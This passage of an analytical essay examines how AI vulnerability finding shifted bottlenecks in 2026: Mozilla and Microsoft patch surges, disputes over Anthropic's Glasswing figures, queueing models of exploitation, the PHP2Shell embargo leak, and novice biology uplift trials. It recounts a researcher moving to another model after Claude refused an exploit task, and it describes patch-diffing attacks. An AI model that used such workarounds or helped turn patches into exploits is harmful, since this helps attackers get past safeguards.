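Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a very different experience with the same model. Its work with Anthropic began before Glasswing. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

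Mozilla then built its own system. It gives a model one file of Firefox's code, tells it the file contains a bug, and asks for a test case that triggers the bug. The model can run its test cases and discard suspected bugs that it can't reproduce. Many copies work on different files at once, and other parts of the system remove duplicates and pass the results to engineers. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* stresses that finding bugs would not have been enough without this process for handling them.

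In most months of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox. It fixed 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April, which was 14 to 21 times the usual monthly number in 2025.

| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
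| Mozilla's other methods, such as feeding the browser random input | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla's AI system therefore found about four-fifths of the bugs. The other 78 or so were still about three times a normal month's total, probably in part because outside researchers were also using AI.

This is good evidence that a shortage of known bugs had been limiting Mozilla's output. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, and engineers could have fixed them at any time if they had known about them. But Mozilla also put more work into the stages after discovery. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla mentions "a lot of work and long days". Mozilla could assign extra people who knew the code and had the authority to change it, which a volunteer maintainer usually can't do. The size of the increase reflects this extra labor as well as better bug finding,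 and a team may not be able to keep up that pace for long.

The comparison between Firefox and the open-source scan is the clearest support in the 2026 data for the bottleneck argument for defenders. Both used the same model, and most of the findings came within a few months of each other, but Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a month, while the 281 projects that had received reports by 22 May had together patched 97 flaws. The cases also differ in that Mozilla searched its own code and didn't have to wait for a stranger's report.

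Companies that checked their own code with a weaker model also fixed more flaws than the open-source projects. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the main reason is that these customers were fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. It doesn't say how serious these flaws were, and it has an interest in promoting the tool.

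### Microsoft and the total for the year

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month. In late 2025 it fixed an average of about 100 flaws a month. It fixed nearly 1,000 in September 2026 and more than 1,400 in October (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). The October figure is higher than the total of 1,261 for all of 2020, Microsoft's previous record year. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*), and the year's total is more than 5,160 (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*).

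Microsoft credits AI with finding so many flaws. It looks like another defender limited mainly by discovery, since its engineers fixed more than ten times as many flaws a month once they knew about them. AI probably helped write the patches too, so the increase may not be due to discovery alone. Outsiders also can't see how many known flaws Microsoft hasn't fixed. If it has a backlog of 10,000, then 1,400 a month may be the most its engineers can handle, and finding more flaws wouldn't increase the number they fix.

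The number of published vulnerabilities across all software roughly doubled, though the exact total depends on how one counts. VulnCheck counted just over 100,000 by mid-November, KIberblick gives 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, and VulnCheck's Glasswing review a few days earlier used 93,450. The monthly figure rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google data reported by Greig.

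Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, but very little of it came from Glasswing's open-source scan. VulnCheck found only 442 published vulnerabilities that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Many other researchers and companies found the rest, and some of the growth occurred only because catalogue numbers are issued more widely.

The total is also a poor measure of discovery, because vendors such as Microsoft normally publish a flaw when they release its fix. The total therefore omits most flaws that vendors have found but not fixed, and part of the doubling comes from vendors fixing more flaws. It also undercounts Mozilla's discoveries, because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself under shared catalogue numbers. In Firefox 150, 316 of these bugs added only three to the total.

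### Disputes over Anthropic's figures

The security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of Glasswing from early on. On 8 June, he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that the project was finding many flaws but "almost none of them has been patched". He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

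A shortage of maintainers' time would explain the low number of patches even if the data are sound. Anthropic also has a good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. As a partial substitute, the ledger contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which anyone can use to check that the details haven't been changed when Anthropic later publishes them. This can show that Anthropic recorded a finding earlier, but not that the flaw was real or serious, so Schneier's complaint about having to trust the company is still partly valid.

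By 2 November, Schneier had accepted that the wider surge was remarkable, writing in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026), "It is a new world out there." This doesn't contradict his earlier view, which was about one company's claims.

Garrity of VulnCheck, who has examined the records most closely, noticed in September that the dashboard showed 421 patches while the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed. In November the counts were 629 and 217. According to KIberblick, the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a fix, even if the maintainer never replied. The ledger seems to lag because Anthropic updates it in large batches and reveals a finding only after its disclosure window has closed. VulnCheck's list of 442 published flaws also suggests that 217 is too low.

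The often-repeated figure of 4,866 flaws "reported and not fixed" has the same problem. It is the number of findings that the ledger lists as reported but not as fixed, and it probably includes about 400 that already have a patch. Poireault describes it as almost 13% of the ledger's 5,276 unique findings, but it is 92% of those findings and 13% of all the candidates.

Even 629 may be too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In those cases Anthropic relies on Claude to search for the patch.

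Garrity's account of duplicates is less convincing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another Anthropic finding. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, and Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Better evidence for his worry is that maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them.

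Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so the 37,966 candidates probably include many bugs that the models found more than once. The count therefore overstates the increase in discovery, though the increase was still enormous.

### How many findings were real and serious

Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its security firms reviewed were real, but the firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. The findings counted as real include duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code.

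Maintainers can be much stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, received five findings that Anthropic's side considered confirmed. After hours of checking, he concluded that only one was a vulnerability, and its severity was low. In November he had 45 reports and had published 34 of them. According to VulnCheck, cURL had assessed 25 of those 34, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity. One project can't represent all 680, but a maintainer with results like these will spend most of their review time on reports that lead to no security fix.

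The severity ratings are also uncertain. When Anthropic sends a finding straight to a maintainer, it uses Claude's rating unless the maintainer supplies another. Up to 175 of the 530 serious flaws reported by May were sent this way, so Claude may have supplied as many as a third of the ratings. Security firms agreed with Mythos's rating for 62.4% of the findings they checked that it had rated high or critical.

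Garrity compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Claude's share is so high partly because Anthropic reports the most serious findings first. Among all 23,019 candidates as of May, Claude had rated 6,202, or 27%, high or critical. Maintainers often disagree with Claude's ratings, which makes it harder to know how much harm the unpatched flaws could do, and some may be bugs that a busy volunteer is right to leave for later.

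### After the patch

None of these counts measures whether patches were installed. One of Glasswing's findings was a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate of a bank's website and make a fake site look genuine. The library's developers have patched it, so it counts as a success on the dashboard. As with Heartbleed, though, devices that contain the library stay vulnerable until their manufacturers supply an update and the owners install it. Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

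The same is true of Microsoft's record months. Security experts told Krebs that the huge releases put extra strain on the companies that test and install them. Bundling hundreds of fixes into one update saves some of that work, but a larger update also contains more changes that could break something. Verizon's figures on patching predate the surge, so they don't show which effect is larger. The share of risks that hospitals dealt with fell sharply in early 2026, which suggests that installation was falling further behind, but that data comes from one security company and covers only one industry.

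These counts are also weak evidence about attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders and sent its findings to maintainers in private, so there was no group of attackers with the same model to compare them with. VulnCheck knows of only two attacks on the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. The usual exploitation share of about 1.4% would imply six, but the difference is too small to mean much. Attackers may have had little use for these flaws, or defenders may have fixed them in time. Mozilla says a single serious bug is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker must also get past the browser's other protections. The 423 fixes in April may therefore have prevented many attacks or hardly any, depending on how many of those bugs attackers would have found and managed to combine.

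## How constraints move and how one side's gains reach the other

The minimum rule describes a chain of work at one moment, but once AI relieves one constraint, another stage becomes the bottleneck. One side's finished work can also help the other, as when attackers use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes.

In the earlier worked example, the gang's exploit writers limited it to five attacks a month once flaw-finding improved. If a later AI system doubled the number of exploits they could write, the gang's output would rise by only 20%, to six attacks a month, because it can't collect money from more than that.

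The bottleneck can also move outside the organisation. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage. In comments quoted by Willison (2026), he said the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three-quarters contained something that needed attention. AI helped him sort the reports and draft fixes, but they still took a huge amount of his time. GitHub, which assigns catalogue numbers (CVEs) to the project's flaws, had slowed from two or three days to three or four weeks. Craig-Wood released his fixes marked "CVE-PENDING" instead of waiting, so the delay wasn't a binding constraint on his repairs.

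### A race between attackers and patches

Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, modelled what happens to a flaw between its creation and its repair. They concluded that speeding up both sides equally can change the number of exploits per flaw from limited to unlimited. In their model, an "exploit" is one use of a flaw by one attacker, and a patch protects everybody as soon as defenders finish it.

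The derivation goes like this:

1. New flaws appear at an average rate γ. Defenders discover each one after a random delay that averages 1/δ, so δ is their discovery rate.
2. Discovered flaws wait in line for a team that can patch μ of them per unit of time. The team's spare patching rate, s = μ − γ, is what it has left after keeping up with new flaws. By a standard result for queues of this kind, waiting and patching together take 1/s on average.
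3. Attackers arrive on their own at a rate λ₀, and each active attacker attracts others at a rate λ. Each one exploits the flaw at a rate θ and then leaves. The number of active attackers therefore grows at the net rate κ = λ − θ, and the expected number at age t is n(t) = (λ₀/κ)(e^(κt) − 1).
4. Multiplying n(t) by θ gives the exploits per unit of time. Adding them up for as long as the flaw stays open gives the expected total, D = ∫ θ n(t) P(T > t) dt, where P(T > t) is the chance that the flaw is still unpatched at age t.

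For old flaws, that chance shrinks roughly like e^(−rt), where r is the smaller of δ and s. The number of attackers grows like e^(κt). If κ is smaller than r, very old flaws add less and less to the total, which stays finite. Otherwise the total has no limit. Expected exploits are therefore finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and also more slowly than the spare patching rate. In that case the formula, slightly rearranged, is

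D = θλ₀ × [δ² + δs + s² − κ(δ + s)] / [δs(δ − κ)(s − κ)]

As κ gets close to δ or s, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and D shoots up.

Cosandal and colleagues start with γ = 0.8, μ = 1, δ = 0.25, λ = 0.4, λ₀ = 0.4 and θ = 0.25. Attacker growth is then 0.15, discovery is 0.25 and spare patching is 0.20. The fraction's numerator is 0.085 and its denominator is 0.00025, so D = 0.1 × 340 = 34 exploits per flaw.

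Flaws in this example stay open for an average of 1/0.25 + 1/0.20 = 9 units of time. A flaw open for exactly that long would be exploited only about seven times. The average is 34 exploits per flaw because some flaws stay open much longer and attackers keep multiplying while they are open.

Now suppose AI doubles the capabilities of both sides. Attackers arrive and attract others twice as fast, so their growth rate becomes 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Discovery rises to 0.50. The team can patch 2 flaws per unit of time, so its spare rate is 2 − 0.8 = 1.20. Discovery has replaced patching as the slower defence, and it is slower than the attackers' growth, so the expected number of exploits is unbounded. Each flaw is exploited a finite number of times, but the rare flaws that nobody discovers for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average has no limit.

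Doubling had unequal effects because two of the three rates are what remains after subtracting a fixed amount. Growth, where the amount is 0.25, became 3.7 times as fast, and spare patching, where it is 0.8, became six times as large. Discovery only doubled because nothing is subtracted from it.

### What the result depends on

Small changes to the example remove the unlimited result. Cosandal and colleagues give the first two rows of this table, and the other three use their formula with different numbers.

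| Case | Attacker growth | Discovery | Spare patching | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Both sides doubled | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No limit |
| Both sides doubled, and defenders move some effort from patching to discovery | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.8 |
| Both sides doubled, and each attacker also exploits flaws twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
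| Everything doubled, including the arrival of new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

The third row uses a theorem from the paper. If defenders can divide a fixed total capacity between discovery and patching, they do best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching rate. A defender who did this after the doubling would suffer far fewer exploits than before AI. A software company whose engineers can both search and patch might manage this, but a hospital's technicians can't become vulnerability researchers whenever the bottleneck moves.

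The fourth row is stranger, since faster attackers do less damage. In the model, an attacker who has exploited a flaw leaves and stops attracting other attackers, so faster ones have less time to attract more. This effect, which Cosandal and colleagues point out, doesn't fit a gang that uses a working exploit on one victim after another. It also means the unlimited result depends on AI not speeding up exploitation itself.

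Doubling everything, as in the last row, leaves each flaw with the same 34 exploits, but twice as many flaws means twice as many exploits per unit of time. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, found the same pattern in April with a simpler model, in which a flaw disappears once somebody patches or exploits it. Five flaws arrived per unit of time and defenders could patch 2.5. When flaw arrivals, exploitation and patching all sped up fourfold, exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time, but the distribution of the backlog didn't change. When everything except patching sped up, exploits rose to 13.23.

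These figures are too low for the model as Yun and colleagues describe it. In the long run, attackers must exploit every flaw that defenders don't patch, so if five flaws arrive and defenders patch at most 2.5, attackers exploit at least 2.5. If the patching team is always busy, the three results should be 2.5, 10 and 17.5. Exploits still rise more when only the attackers speed up (sevenfold) than when both sides do (fourfold).

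The two papers therefore define "equal" acceleration differently. Yun and colleagues speed up the arrival of flaws along with everything else, whereas Cosandal and colleagues hold the creation of new flaws fixed. Reality probably falls between these two assumptions, since AI doesn't add flaws to old programs but may lead people to write new code faster.

A bigger problem is that Cosandal and colleagues model a steady state. Their defender starts with an average of only 0.8/0.25 = 3.2 undiscovered flaws, and faster discovery makes flaws join the patching queue sooner without ever making the queue longer. But in 2026, AI uncovered flaws that had built up over decades. If the unit of time is a week and AI finds 50 old flaws at once, a team with spare capacity to patch 0.2 flaws a week needs 250 weeks, almost five years, to clear them. Doubling its total patching capacity cuts that to about 42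 weeks. Patching, rather than discovery as in the example, limited the volunteer maintainers during the surge. Discovery could become their bottleneck once the old flaws are patched.

"Unbounded" is also accurate only if attackers multiply forever. Yun and colleagues studied more than 4,000 flaws in open-source projects and found that very long patching delays were much more common than the standard formulas allow. With such delays, any steady growth in attackers would make the expected number of exploits infinite, even at the starting point. That can't be true, because there are only so many attackers and victims. In a second version from Cosandal and colleagues, interest in a flaw fades at a rate β, so the average number of exploits can't exceed e^(λ/β), however slow the defenders are. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, one pair of values they use, the limit is about 148. It is still sensible to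 worry that the flaws left open longest may do most of the damage.

### What attackers learn from a fix

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, but neither model includes any way for attackers to learn from defenders' work. An attacker compares the old code with the new code to see which lines changed, works out what input the old version handled badly, and tries that input on machines that still run that version. Open-source projects usually discuss a fix in public before releasing it, so attackers can start the comparison before the fix is available to install.

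Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw how quickly attempts to exploit a flaw can now follow a published fix. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that he had posted a fix for a path traversal flaw in an OCaml web library. Such a flaw lets a specially written web address make a server return files outside the folder it is supposed to share. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests of the kind that would exploit the flaw. Willison quotes him as saying that a release within a week or two would normally be reasonable.

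The requests alone are weak evidence, because automated scanners constantly try path traversal on websites. Madhavapeddy's experiment is more convincing. In a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he says his AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", so he could have used it well before the public patch. When Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. He knows OCaml far better than most attackers, but that expertise matters less when an agent can start from a rough description.

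A patch gives less protection to people who install it late when AI helps attackers turn it into an attack sooner. Suppose an organisation takes 43 days to install a patch, the median in Verizon's data, and attackers used to need 30 days to turn a patch into an attack. The organisation was exposed for 13 days. If AI cuts the attackers' work to one day, the organisation is exposed for 42 days, even though it installs patches as quickly as before. Publishing more patches gives attackers more flaws to choose from during those days, though they still need the labour to exploit them.

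Defenders also learn from attackers. An attacker who uses a secret flaw risks revealing it, and firms run decoy servers to record such attempts. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, expects working exploits written by AI to help maintainers confirm reported flaws and help organisations decide which patches to install first. Apart from these uses, he thinks AI that writes exploits will "starkly favor attackers", as long as they have good flaws to exploit.

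### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, word leaked of two critical flaws in PHP, which ran on about 70% of the websites whose server language was known. The flaws let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in. In this case, the bottleneck moved from one stage to the next, and attackers learned from the defenders' preparations.

For at least one of the flaws, the original problem was fixing it, not finding it. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, reports that the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, found the flaw in 2024 but couldn't agree on a fix. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, says researchers found several worrying bugs that year that went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Both may be true, since it is easy to put off fixing a bug that seems harmless.

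Pearlman (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, recounts that in early August researchers at the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, then found the missing exploit, a way to take over machines running PHP. Writing a safe fix became urgent. The fix changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. A small group kept the secret for about ten weeks, and the biggest web hosts received patches before the public release on 21 October.

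Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that on 20 October, a day before the scheduled patch, someone posted the flaws' catalogue numbers on a public forum, along with the affected versions and the kind of attack they allowed. Calif then accidentally published a video of its working exploit, according to Pearlman. The next morning Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-made software packages, published packages containing the fix, which attackers could compare with the old code.

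Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that breaking the embargo was the wrong decision. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation had justified it, but Barnes argues that those reports don't hold up. With any embargo, if attackers already know about the flaw, secrecy only delays defenders, but an early release may reveal it to attackers who don't.

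At least some attackers seem to have had a head start. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches and three days before the leak. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a request that resembled an exploit and reached the firm's decoys on the evening of the leak, about 16 hours before the patch. A second kind of attempt began on 21 October, a little over two hours after the planned release time. The decoys recorded only nine source addresses in the first 48 hours and couldn't show whether any attempt would have worked. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reports mass activity shortly after the patches came out.

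By then, installation was the bottleneck. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) says that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to confirm it had installed. None of those tasks requires a better flaw-finding model. The flaws affected versions going back to PHP 5.4, but OffSeq lists fixes only for 7.4 and later, so operators running anything older had to upgrade, take their sites down or find other protection.

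The feared wave of mass attacks didn't come at first. Whittaker credits the early distribution of patches, but also notes that the flaws were hard to exploit. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that many sites went offline before the release as a precaution. Attackers may also have lacked the labour to exploit so many servers at once. These things happened together, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered most. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

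Attackers still did real damage. A week after the release, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government. Many servers remained unpatched at the end of October.

### Will attackers run out of zero-days?

Chauvin thinks defenders will eventually win the search for unknown flaws. Until recently, he argues, attackers and defenders each examined a small part of an enormous amount of code, so they rarely found the same flaws and defenders' discoveries took little away from attackers. With AI, searching nearly all of that code takes little effort. If defenders find every flaw in a program, attackers have no zero-days left in it. Checking new code before release would strengthen the effect, because no unpatched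 copy would ever have been in use.

The middle of this process could be unpleasant, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, both sides search independently, and defenders immediately fix what they find. If attackers find a share a of the flaws and defenders find a share d, attackers are left with 1,000 × a × (1 − d) flaws that defenders haven't fixed.

| Attackers find | Defenders find | Flaws that only attackers know |
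|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 48 |
| 5% | 75% | 13 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 75% | 75% | 188 |
| 95% | 95% | 48 |

If attackers and defenders are equally skilled and search independently, the supply of flaws known only to attackers grows until each side finds half the flaws, and it returns to its original level only when each finds 95%. But the searches may not be independent. Chauvin expects two people who run the same model on the same code to find many of the same flaws, which is good for defenders. If both sides found exactly the same 75%, attackers would have no zero-days. The attackers' supply therefore depends heavily on how much the two sides' findings overlap, which nobody has measured well.

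Chauvin estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, probably found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the programs it reviewed. He reasons that nobody had searched most of that code before, so the model found many easy flaws, and that severe flaws tend to be easy to spot for someone reading the right code. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. He calls the estimate a best guess and accepts that some kinds of flaw are harder to see, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two operations.

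WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* also raises the hope that discovery will peak and calmer years will follow, but the research it describes suggests the peak could be some way off. A team at Arizona State University used older GPT models to find about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Anthropic's Mythos had reportedly found 479. When the team organised its models' work in a similar way, it found about 600, and after training them on the properties of known flaws it found about 1,000. The team then couldn't write reports and proposed fixes fast enough to keep up.

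If the 479 flaws had been 70 to 80% of all those in the kernel, the total would have been about 600 to 680, so finding 1,000 would have been impossible. This doesn't refute Chauvin, because his estimate covers only severe flaws and the reported totals don't separate them from minor ones. But the higher count does show that better methods can uncover many more flaws without a new generation of models.

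The PHP flaws pose a different problem for Chauvin's argument, because people knew about one of them for two years before anyone could exploit it. If stronger models keep turning apparently harmless bugs into usable vulnerabilities, the supply of vulnerabilities isn't fixed, and finding 75% of today's may leave many to find later. OffSeq also classes one of the PHP flaws as a "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, and Chauvin lists this type among those that are harder to find. Still, defenders would also reduce the number of bugs that could become exploitable later if they fixed bugs without waiting for proof that someone can exploit them.

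There is less disagreement about old systems. Chauvin himself expects 2026 and 2027 to be rough because patches reveal flaws and people install them slowly. Attackers could run out of zero-days and still have N-days for years, especially on devices that nobody can update. He also expects AI agents that break into live networks to remain a problem after unknown flaws become scarce. His forecast that defenders win in the long run is therefore about finding flaws in code, not about whether cybercrime will fall.

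### Early access for defenders

If attackers and defenders will both eventually have a capability, one response is to give it to defenders first. *Asymmetry by Design* (June 2025) called for "differential access" to AI with cyber capabilities, which would restrict riskier systems more tightly but give defenders priority at every level of restriction. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes Project Glasswing as this kind of access. The PHP flaws were discovered through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gave open-source projects access to restricted models.

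If a head start lets defenders find 75% of the flaws while attackers still find 5%, the attackers' private supply falls from 48 to 13 (second row of the table above). This calculation assumes that defenders immediately fix every flaw they find, and the head start helps much less when fixes are installed slowly.

Suppose defenders get a flaw-finding model 90 days before attackers do. They find a flaw on the first day and publish a patch on day 31, and the typical user installs it on day 74, still within the head start. Exclusive access to the model protects users for only 31 of the 90 days, because attackers can read the patch once it is published, even without the model. After that, users' protection depends on how quickly they install the patch.

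A head start for defenders can leave slow users with more publicly known flaws. Suppose a program has 100 unknown flaws, five of which attackers would have found. Defenders find and patch all 100. The 80% of users who install the patches immediately are protected from those five. The rest now run a program with 100 publicly known flaws instead of five secret ones. They may not be much worse off, since attackers often need only one usable flaw and people who patch late probably have older flaws already. Prompt users still benefit greatly, so this is a reason to help slow users rather than to leave flaws unfound.

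Early access to the *patch* is more useful when installation is the constraint. The biggest PHP hosts had time to protect their servers before most attackers knew about the flaw, and a single host can protect many websites without their owners doing anything. But every extra recipient could leak the patch. If each of 50 organisations has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Ten weeks is also a long time to keep a secret when a rumour may be enough for an AI agent to find the flaw.

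Small organisations are the hardest to include. A commenter on Schneier's post quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that "mom and pop" maintainers lack access to the best models. A hospital with two technicians is unlikely to receive patches before their public release, but a warning that gives a date but few details can still help it somewhat. Before the PHP release, European and British authorities told organisations to prepare for immediate patching, and the EU's response team suggested isolating internet-facing applications where that wasn't possible. A day's warning is enough to find out which machines run PHP and arrange for someone to restart them.

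## The same comparison for biological threats

Attack and defence both involve much more physical work in biology than in computer security. A programmer can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine maker has to test the vaccine on people and then manufacture every dose.

An attacker needs knowledge of a dangerous agent, materials and equipment, and the hands-on skill to use them. Part of that skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as how to notice early that an experiment is going wrong. A defender has to detect the outbreak, design a countermeasure such as a vaccine, test it in trials, manufacture it and distribute it. Language models help most directly with the attacker's knowledge and the defender's design work.

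Throughput is a poor measure for an attacker who only needs to succeed once. What matters is the chance of getting through every stage. If the stages are independent, that chance is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of success at one stage. Unlike under the minimum rule, doubling the chance at any stage doubles the total. But no chance can exceed 100%, so perfecting a stage that already works 80% of the time raises the total only 1.25 times, while perfecting one that works 5% of the time raises it twentyfold. The weakest stage still offers the most room for uplift.

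### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on how much AI helps people in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

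Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.76). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. Growing cells came closest to significance, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059).

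People with AI did tend to get further before they failed. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a small reduction in success as well as a large increase.

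The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also received a laboratory and materials, so the trial couldn't measure how hard those are to obtain, and some of the work was simplified. The 39 sessions totalled 156 hours, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer.

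The models used in the trial are now out of date. Most participants' work relied on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests before release couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The trial doesn't show that those safeguards were unnecessary, least of all for later models.

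### Wrong advice and missing skill

Models of the same generation helped novices far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate appears to be a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that a lack of skill explained at most part of the novices' difficulty in the laboratory. The novices also lacked some of the knowledge they needed. Working for the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, the three went through the participants' chat logs and notebooks. One of the core tasks began with choosing the right materials and method from a list, a step that needed only a computer. The original study had recorded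 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used the wrong ones.

| Progress through the task | People in the AI group | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used materials and a method that could have worked | 29 | 48% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

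Perfect planning advice and the same 41% success rate in the laboratory would have produced about 25 successes instead of 12. Perfect laboratory technique with the same faulty plans would have produced 29. Planning and manual skill therefore limited success about equally. The estimate of 25 may be too high, because people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory.

According to the reanalysis, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions than the 2025 models did. A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift, with manual skill as the main remaining limit. The strength of that limit is disputed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on inexperience for security, because they think the simplest forms of misuse need only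 basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the participants *without* AI succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected novices to find hard. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all the core tasks.

Newer trials add little so far. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether its Beam model helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, lists two laboratory trials from 2025, with eight and ten participants. The eight-person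 trial found no evidence of uplift, and the ten-person trial found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it.

Automation could eventually relieve the shortage of manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. An attacker would also need access to such a laboratory, and its owner could refuse suspicious requests.

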